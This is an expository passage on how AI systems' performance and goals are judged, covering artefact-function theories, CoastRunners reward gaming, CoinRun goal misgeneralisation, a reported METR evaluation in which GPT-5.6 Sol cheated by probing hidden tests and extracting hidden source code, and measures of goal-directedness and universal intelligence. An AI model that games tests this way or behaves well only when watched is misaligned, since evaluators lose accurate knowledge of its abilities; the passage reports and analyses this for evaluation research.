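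A developer also has more than one goal, so the claim must specify which one sets the standard. Most companies build products to make money. If that goal set the standard, useless software would count as performing well as long as customers kept paying for it. The claim has to be about what the developer wants the product to do, rather than what the developer hopes to gain by selling it. Even then, the advertisement, the specification and the engineers' private hopes may differ on what the product should do.

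### The system's own goal

If a system really is autonomous, perhaps we should judge it by its own goal. The 2001 white paper recommends that an intelligent system have an internal measure of success to find out how well a strategy worked. A delivery robot might score itself by the number of doors it passes per hour.

In practice, a system's goals often come from its developer. Covrigaru and Lindsay call goals *built-in* if they exist when the system starts and *acquired* if they arise later. They also separate *endogenous* goals, which the system creates through its own learning or problem-solving, from *exogenous* ones, which someone outside the system has already formulated. Built-in goals are exogenous. They argue that if a system has no built-in goals, any goal it pursues on command belongs to the person who gave the command. They think a system can still be autonomous when others supply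 its goals, because it only needs to be able to choose between independent goals and doesn't have to invent them.

Their formal definition shows how hard it can be even to write down a system's goal. They define a goal as a pair

G = {s, F}

where *s* is the system's current state and *F* is the set of final states it is trying to reach, and *s* must lie outside *F*. But a thermostat in a room at 21 °C is already where it is supposed to be, and its job is to stay there. Covrigaru and Lindsay admit that their definition leaves out goals of this kind. They also think that autonomy is in the eye of the beholder, since an observer has to decide whether to see something as pursuing a goal.

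NIST's 2000 white paper has a similar gap. In the kind of controller it describes, every level receives its goal from the broader level above it, but the paper leaves open who creates the goal at the top and whether the system could formulate that goal internally. It lists these questions under "Feature X. The unknown feature."

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues for a stricter condition: a system has its own goals and acts for itself only if, like a living organism, it maintains and reproduces its own organisation. He considers anything else a tool whose intelligence derives from whoever designed or uses it. He also points out that a tester wants the agent to win the game, while the agent may only want to fit the game into its own purposes. For example, a cat put in a puzzle box to see whether it can escape may be trying to sleep instead.

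If a machine did have endogenous goals, judging it by them would help explain its behaviour but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to buy it. Suppose the hospital robot came to prefer quiet corridors and stopped visiting the busy wards. It might do very well by its own standard while patients went without medicine. An observer would also have to infer the preference from what the robot did, and several different goals usually fit the same behaviour.

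### Where an artefact's function comes from

Someone who favours judging a system only against its developer's goal could argue that every artefact has a *function*, something it is for, which its maker gives it. A system would then perform well by carrying out that function, whatever the hospital or the patients want. Philosophers have proposed several theories of where functions come from, and not all of them support this argument.

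Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that any theory of artifact function must allow for failure and for functions in things that nobody has used. It must also distinguish a thing's function from its accidental effects and unusual uses, and a broken thing from one that never had a function. A thing's function therefore can't be simply whatever it can do, because a broken toaster is still for making toast even though it can't make any. It also can't be whatever people currently use the thing for, because putting a monitor on a laptop doesn't turn the laptop into a monitor stand.

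Intentionalists think a thing's function is what its maker intended it to do. Eaton describes this as the dominant view and quotes Valerie Hardcastle, who thinks we can learn the function of a microwave oven by talking to microwave engineers. In Randall Dipert's classification, a stone you pick up and hammer with is an *instrument*, and a stone you have shaped for hammering is a *tool*. A claw hammer is an *artefact* in the full sense, because its maker also intends people to recognise it as a tool. For Amie Thomasson, a thing belongs to an artefact kind only if its maker intended to make something of that kind and largely succeeded.

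On these views, a thing malfunctions when it doesn't do what its maker intended. That fits ordinary breakdowns well, but Thomasson's condition has an odd consequence for complete failures. If an inventor sells a machine as a lie detector and it can't detect any lies, it arguably wouldn't count as a lie detector at all, even a bad one.

One of Eaton's two objections to intentionalism is that it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to pass into a lifeless object. This seems weak to me against the theory's more careful defenders, who can treat having a function as a relation between the object and a person, like being somebody's birthday present.

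The other objection is stronger, because makers often produce something useful by accident. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to treat malaria. An intentionalist can reply that somebody noticed the accident and then deliberately made more. But that reply implies that the product gets its function from the later choice to copy it, as Eaton thinks, rather than from its first making.

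In *Produced to Use*, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2009) start from use instead. They argue that functions can't be the basis of an account of artefacts, and describe artefacts as objects embedded in *use plans*, which are series of actions with an object that lead to some goal. For the hospital robot, the plan might be to put the medicine in the drawer, enter the ward number and walk away. Designers devise such plans and communicate them, for example in a manual, but users can devise plans too. If a nurse follows the plan with good reason to expect it to work and the medicine doesn't arrive, the robot has malfunctioned. If she enters the wrong ward number, she has misused it.

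For Ruth Millikan and Beth Preston, an artefact's function is roughly whatever earlier examples did that explains why people kept making copies. Hospitals keep ordering delivery robots because earlier ones delivered medicines, so a new robot that can't leave its charging station is malfunctioning, even if it has never worked. Eaton defends a theory of this type. Such a theory lets us find the function of a tool whose maker died without leaving notes.

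The historical theory has trouble with the first example of a new kind, which has no predecessors. Millikan answers that a new device can derive a function from its designer's intention. Preston accepts that a novel prototype has no proper function yet. This limitation is serious for autonomous systems, because many are new and their buyers want to know whether they work before anybody has copied them.

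### Five hard cases

For most products, these theories give the same answer. The maker wants the robot to carry medicines, the manual explains how to use it for that, and hospitals reorder it because it carries them. The theories differ when something unusual happens.

Pfizer's scientists developed sildenafil to treat angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The trial results were disappointing, but some of the men taking it reported erections. Pfizer then tested it for erectile dysfunction and began selling it as Viagra in 1998. If the original goal permanently set the standard, Viagra would count as a failure. A defender of the developer's standard can reply that Pfizer changed its goal. That reply works for Viagra, but doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions the manufacturer never had in mind. If the patients recover, the drug has performed well for them, whether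 or not the manufacturer ever adopts their goal. Houkes and Vermaas can say that the doctors have created a new use plan. Under the historical theory, the new use also counts, but only once companies are making the drug because of its new effect.

Suppose a criminal builds a bot that phones people and talks them into sending money. It makes 1,000 calls at a cost of £1,000, and two people send £300 each, so the criminal loses £400. An improved version persuades 40 people and makes him £11,000. The improved bot is better at fraud, and we can say so without approving of it, just as Geach thought we could call a man a good burglar without commending him. This case supports the developer's standard, since we would say that the first bot failed. But the victims lost £600 to the first bot and £12,000 to the second, so a police force would rank the bots the other way round, using a measure just as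 real as the criminal's.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on past decisions by managers who hired 30% of qualified men and 15% of equally qualified women. The model agrees with the managers 95% of the time and recommends men and women at the same two rates. It has done very well if the developer's goal was to predict the managers' decisions, but if the goal was to find the best employees, it is rejecting many of them. Applicants have their own grounds for complaint, and using the model may be illegal. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, and here the rate for women is half the rate for men.

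Developers don't always judge a system only by the narrower goal. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had learned from past applications, mostly from men, to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The historical theory is less helpful here, because it's unclear which history counts. Training shaped the model to copy the managers, but employers might keep paying for it because it saves their recruiters time, and on either account the model isn't malfunctioning.

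A system can meet its specification and still perform badly if the specification is wrong. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly after launch. On Ariane 5, a number related to horizontal speed became too large for the software to convert, and the guidance computers shut down. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, noted that the supplier had followed its specification, which required the processor to stop after such an error. The specification had not included Ariane 5's trajectory.

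The developer's standard correctly counts the failed Ariane 5 flight as a failure, as long as the goal is to reach orbit rather than to satisfy the document. It works less well when the goal itself is mistaken. The maker of the hospital robot might want it to be as fast as possible, while the wards need it to arrive at predictable times because a nurse has to be there to sign for the medicine. The robot could then meet its maker's goal and still do badly at the job the hospital bought it for.

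A developer can build a system without a particular task in mind. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can draft a contract, debug software or explain a poem. If the developer's goal is for the model to be useful for whatever people ask, nobody can score its performance against that goal until someone makes a request. The user supplies the task and often devises the use plan too.

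Weng (2008), in *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, described a similar shift before such models existed. In traditional AI, an engineer receives a task, analyses it and builds a machine to do it. In Weng's preferred approach, the programmer doesn't know the tasks in advance, and the machine has to work out what they require, as a child does at school. He was writing about robots that develop through experience, so the comparison is only partial. A language model's developers do choose its training, test it on particular tasks and decide which requests it should refuse. Their goals still matter, but they aren't enough to judge whether the model drafted a particular tenant's contract well.

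### Products that fail at their stated function

The developer's goal still matters despite these cases. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that debates about AI ethics tend to skip the question of whether they do. For example, people debating whether a program uses personal data fairly may assume that the program does what its vendor claims.

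Raji and colleagues collected cases from a public repository of AI incidents and sorted the failures by cause. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others had engineering mistakes, broke down after deployment, or came with false or exaggerated claims about what they could do. In one case, a system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

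The developer's stated goal is useful as a minimum test because a vendor can hardly dismiss its own advertisement, even if it treats a patient's or an applicant's standard as somebody else's concern. The impossible tasks also show why popularity is poor evidence of performance. Preston uses the term *phantom functions* for functions that artefacts can't perform but that people believe in, and so keep reproducing the artefacts, as with a lucky charm. A program sold as a way to detect criminality from faces could stay on the market for the same reason.

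The cases show how AI products fail, but not how often, because a repository of incidents doesn't record the products that worked. They also predate the spread of general-purpose chatbots. Some later work supports the argument for one class of product, systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future behaviour. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, found recurring flaws in these systems that undermined the developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

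Other evidence shows that AI products can do what their makers promise. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening among about 80,000 women in Sweden. Screening with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with the standard two readings by radiologists, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The developer and a hospital short of radiologists could both call that a success. But a woman who attends screening also wants to lower her chance of dying from breast cancer, and finding more tumours doesn't by itself show that AI support does this.

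## When a system scores well by means its designer did not intend

Evaluators often have to measure a substitute for the outcome they care about, as in the Swedish screening trial, because the outcome itself is slow, expensive or hard to observe. The substitute does no harm as long as the two rise and fall together, but a system that gets very good at raising the substitute can do so without improving the outcome.

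A single score does not distinguish between three things that can differ. The *intended goal* is the outcome the designer wanted. The *stated measure* is the performance measure the designer wrote down, for example as code that awards points. The *behavioural goal* is the outcome the system's behaviour actually serves.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a well-known case in which the stated measure differed from the intended goal. In the computer game CoastRunners, most players think the goal is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. It then trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*,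 which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Measured by score, it plays better than people do, even though it does worse at the intended goal of finishing the race than a beginner who comes last.

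Nothing went wrong with the agent's learning. It found a better way to get points than finishing the race, and points were all that OpenAI had asked for. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a case of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal so that it doesn't have to reach the finish before it learns anything. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are *potential-based*. Suppose every position on the course has a potential Φ, such as the distance along the track, and each move earns

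Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

If a boat is scored by its progress along the course, going 50 metres forward and circling back gains 50 points and then loses them, so a closed loop adds nothing to the score (ignoring any discount for later rewards). But in CoastRunners, the targets gave points again on every lap.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also considered inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but saw that this could go wrong too. An agent that had learned from games where driving off the road carries little penalty might conclude that doing so doesn't matter much when the stakes are higher.

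### Incompetence and a different aim

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct measure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates new levels. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

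Getting the coin and going right earned the same points on every training level, so even a perfect training score couldn't show which goal the agent had learned. In the new levels, the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than the intended goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

On a test level, an agent that runs into the first enemy scores 0, and so does an agent that clears every obstacle but leaves the coin behind. Someone who saw only the scores would call both incompetent and might prescribe more training. That could help the first agent, but more training on the same training levels would only make the second clear the obstacles faster and still miss the coin.

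Langosco and colleagues told these failures apart by counting levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from levels where it reached the end without the coin. They also let the agent pass through the end wall, to test whether it had learned to go to the wall or to go right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of one system had learned different goals, so a system may not always have a single goal.

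Sometimes the designer's intended goal is also incomplete. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer meant lines, but training had never required the designer or the agent to choose between colour and shape.

More varied training helps. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. Rarer exceptions are harder to learn from, because they barely affect the average reward. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always goes right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, and training that maximises the average may never correct this. *Regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score,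 is still the full 10 points on that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which approximately maximises average reward can produce goal misgeneralisation, while training which approximately minimises the largest regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralisation, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

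Detecting an unintended strategy depends on someone changing the test so that the strategy fails, for example by moving the coin that a game-playing agent was trained to collect. Even that may not reveal the strategy if the system can recognise that it is being tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the argument that success becomes weaker evidence of shared goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well.

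### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published three very different estimates of the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all on the same set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person ten hours, but it can't necessarily run for ten hours itself.

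To find the horizon, METR needs an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person and a record of which tasks the model completes. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p(t)* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the horizon.

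The curve can be so flat that reclassifying a few runs on long tasks moves the horizon estimate a long way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies that *b* is about 0.6. On that curve, doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and the slope stayed the same, its 50% horizon would double. Even without any dispute about cheating, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

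METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness, the software through which a model works on the tasks. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

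| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR thinks its tasks give reliable results, and excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

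The three rows differ because each uses a different rule for what counts as success in the same environment. A larger sample would narrow the intervals but wouldn't remove this difference. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to write a program that passes a set of hidden tests. A model given the same job finds the tests and writes code that passes them but does nothing else useful. The model succeeded if the task was to pass the tests, but not if it was to write a working program.

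Counting that run as a success also credits the model with 40 hours of work, which is how long a person needs to write the program honestly. Finding the tests is a different job, and the 40-hour figure doesn't show how long that would take a person. So the estimate of over 270 hours isn't the length of any job the model has shown it can do as intended.

Leaving the runs out may overstate the model's ability. If a model cheats mostly when it's stuck, the remaining runs will come disproportionately from tasks it finds easy. Counting the runs as failures may understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. As with CoinRun, a zero doesn't show whether the system lacked the skill or used it for something else. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might have raised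 the lowest estimate without any change to the model.

For a company that wants working software, the 11.3-hour estimate is the most relevant of the three, since cheating doesn't produce what the company is paying for. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The estimate that counts cheating as success is more than 20 times the standard estimate for Opus 4.6.

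METR nevertheless believed, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

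Scores depend on the choice of tasks as well as the rule for scoring them. When METR (2026) introduced a new task suite and new evaluation software in January, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, although none of those models had changed. When Metavert read the data file for METR's tracker on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that new models may appear in the tracker late or not at all.

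### Reading a goal off behaviour

METR knew which goal it had assigned, but sometimes an evaluator has to find out what goal a system's behaviour serves before measuring how well it serves that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which we are justified in describing a system as having goals when the description helps us predict what it will do. For example, you may not be able to predict a strong chess program's next move, but if you assume that it is trying to win, you can predict that it will beat you.

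Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a way to measure how well a system serves such a goal in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). You rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst according to the goal, and count how many are at least as good as the one that happened. The score, in *bits of optimisation*, is

bits = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good / number of possible outcomes)

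Suppose a robot stocks the shelves of a hospital pharmacy, and there are 1,024 possible arrangements. The designer wants nurses to find medicines quickly, and the robot's arrangement ranks 512th by that measure. Half of all arrangements are at least as good, so the robot scores −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. But the same arrangement is the best of all 1,024 at shortening the robot's own journeys. By that measure, it scores −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits, a result that chance would produce once in 1,024 attempts. The robot therefore seems barely better than chance to the designer but very effective to an observer who has noticed the shorter journeys.

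The count treats every arrangement as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of an outcome at least this good if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. If the order in which the boxes usually arrive already gives a one-in-four chance of the shortest journeys, the robot's 10 bits become 2. The evaluator has to choose the default, and there may be no obviously correct one. The measure also doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another, so a pharmacy that saves nurses an hour a day and one that saves them a minute could get the same number of bits.

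### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

Each of the 1,024 arrangements is the best under some ordering, so an observer who chooses the ordering after seeing the result can award 10 bits to any robot, even one that placed the boxes at random. Yudkowsky himself raised this worry, asking how you would know, after 30 coin flips gave a random-looking string, that a mind didn't want that exact string.

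He replies that the goal has to make the whole description shorter. Picking out one arrangement from 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. Saying that the robot wanted precisely this arrangement also takes 10 bits, so the description gets no shorter. But the goal of shortening its own journeys also applies to other pharmacies. Suppose that stating this goal takes 15 bits, and that the robot chooses the best of 1,024 arrangements for it in each of 20 pharmacies. Those 15 bits then replace 200. You could also infer the goal from the first ten pharmacies and predict the arrangements in the other ten, which you couldn't do with a goal invented for a single arrangement.

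Yudkowsky adds that we can attribute a goal to a system only if no description without goals is better. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. These replies rule out most silly goals, but they don't make the choice of goal automatic, because the length of a goal depends partly on the language you state it in.

MacDermott and colleagues turned the reply from prediction into a measure. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who assumes that the mouse moves at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Someone who assumes that it is after the cheese, but imperfectly, can do better by giving 0.8 to the direction of the cheese. Their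 average is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the improvement, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it, because the cheese's position predicts both animals' movements equally well. The measure shows how strongly the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour rather than how good the mouse is at getting the cheese.

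An evaluator who measures goal-directedness towards a system's own actions will find trivial goals, because any program that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed towards those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards results in the environment, and they concede that measuring a language model's directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. Their method requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough, and they tried it only in a small grid world.

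Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Their most persuasive argument is about how finely to describe a goal, since a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also argue that once two mice react to each other's decisions, working out what each is aiming for soon takes an impractical amount of computation. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

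Experiments can settle some questions of detail. A tester could swap the cheese for bread, much as Langosco and colleagues let their agent through the wall. But each experiment distinguishes only between goals that somebody thought to compare, and there are always more. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover a system's one true goal, but less so for an evaluator who wants to know whether the intended goal predicts the system's behaviour better than a few likely rivals, such as "go right" or "pass the tests".

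### Ability and the use of ability

The mouse's score still mixes what it aims for with how skilled it is. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might do its best, reach the cheese 60% of the time and score only 0.02. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses. They don't read the goal off behaviour. They state it in the prompt, and define goal-directedness as

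GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

The tasks involve stacking virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. The researchers separately test how accurately the model can estimate a single block's height, then use those errors to simulate the towers it would build if it took the same care in the larger task.

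Suppose random pairs make towers averaging 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Then GD = (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has, and so can outscore a more skilful model that doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini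 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness may be a lasting property of a model. But all the tasks used blocks, and the researchers wanted hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before relying on the measure. They also left out "thinking" models, which tended to invent the environment's responses. The method also assumes that a model performs at its best on the short tests of ability. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

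A low score may also result from a model's training rather than laziness. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops after one measurement may therefore be pursuing its developer's goal instead of the evaluator's.

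## Intelligence as average success over many goals

A model that stacks virtual blocks well, as in the tests by Everitt and colleagues, may do badly at other tasks. One response is to test a system on every task that anyone could program and combine the results. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worked out the mathematics of this idea. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that most of them amount to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They thought Albus's definition was especially close to their own, because he also wanted an intelligent system to succeed in many circumstances.

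### Agents, environments and reward

In this framework, the system under test is an *agent* that takes turns with an environment. The environment sends an observation and a number called the *reward*, and the agent responds with an action. The agent starts with no information about how the environment works or what earns reward, so it has to learn by trying. It always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so a tester can set a goal without language by choosing what to reward, much as a trainer gives a dog treats for doing a trick.

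The agent's score in an environment is V, its expected total reward there. The interaction may go on forever, so Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.

In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" has V = 0.5. An agent that guesses at random has V = 1/3.

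Now suppose that each coin lands heads 90% of the time, so that two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. An agent guesses "one" for three rounds, notices the bias, and guesses "two" from then on. The first three rounds carry 7/8 of the available reward, so

V = 0.18 × 7/8 + 0.81 × 1/8 ≈ 0.26

If the game instead gave a reward of 0.01 for each correct guess over 100 rounds, the same agent would have V = 0.18 × 0.03 + 0.81 × 0.97 ≈ 0.79. How much the agent gains by learning depends on when the game gives rewards. Legg and Hutter treat the two reward schedules as different environments and include both.

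### More weight for simpler environments

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that if several hypotheses fit the data, you should prefer the simplest. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which we would think an odd answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

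They measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of a trillion bits has no such short program, so its K is about a trillion.

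Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2 to the power of −K. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer can simulate and that keeps the total reward within 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs: a coin game of 2 bits, a maze of 3 bits and a stockroom of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A is a stockroom specialist that earns 0.2 in the coin game, 0.2 in the maze and 1.0 in the stockroom. Agent B earns 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Their scores are

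Υ(A) = 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.106

Υ(B) = 0.6/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.216

B scores about twice as high, although A does its own job perfectly, and the measure is meant to produce this result. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays superbly but can do nothing else. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it adds little to Deep Blue's score. A very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

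*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer could carry out the calculation.

### Tests that approximate the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for an ordinary agent either, because K is not computable. To find the shortest program for an environment, you could run every possible program, starting with the shortest, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all. If a short program is still running after a year, you may be unable to tell whether it will eventually produce the right output. You can find a program that works, so you know K is at most that program's length, but in general you can't rule out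 a shorter one.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids this problem by generating programs at random. If you toss a coin to choose each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024. Simple environments therefore come up more often, and a plain average of the agent's rewards already has approximately the right weights. Legg and Veness called this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

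Their reference machine was based on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. A random first bit in each program determined whether the sign of every reward was reversed, so an agent acting at random would average zero.

They tested several learning programs in episodes of up to 100,000 rounds. In the longest episodes, an agent that acted at random came last, followed by one that learned which action earned the most reward on average but ignored its observations. Three versions of *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, did best. In shorter episodes, the agents' scores fell. MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, apparently because it learned slowly, while the others stayed in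 the same order.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. They acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct", only that the theory behaves as predicted. All the agents were designed to learn from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how the test would rank systems of very different kinds. Many of the environments were also trivial. Nearly 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, although the sampling method shifted much of the testing towards longer ones.

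Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already objected to giving simple environments so much weight. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight, so a genius who is bad at simple things would get a low score. Many of these environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so good and bad agents score the same in them.

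A long program doesn't guarantee a difficult environment either. Suppose an environment offers ten choices between left and right, and only one sequence of choices leads to anything complicated. An agent that chooses at random will find that sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average. The rest of the time, the environment will seem simple, although its program is long.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an *anytime test* to deal with these problems. They would use only environments in which the agent can still affect its reward, whatever it has done. They would also replace K with a measure that adds the logarithm of the computing time to the program's length. With a base-2 logarithm, a 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps to respond counts as 30 bits. The test adjusts its difficulty to the agent's level, and the tester can stop it at any moment, though a longer test gives a more accurate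 score. They intended the test for people, animals and machines, however fast or slow.

A group that included both of them tried a related prototype on people and on software, using small environments of 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than simple Q-learning, and suspect that this was because random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. That seems plausible, but it's awkward for a test meant to be universal, because the same people could presumably have followed a recipe or found their way to the station, and the Q-learning program could not.

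### The choice of reference machine

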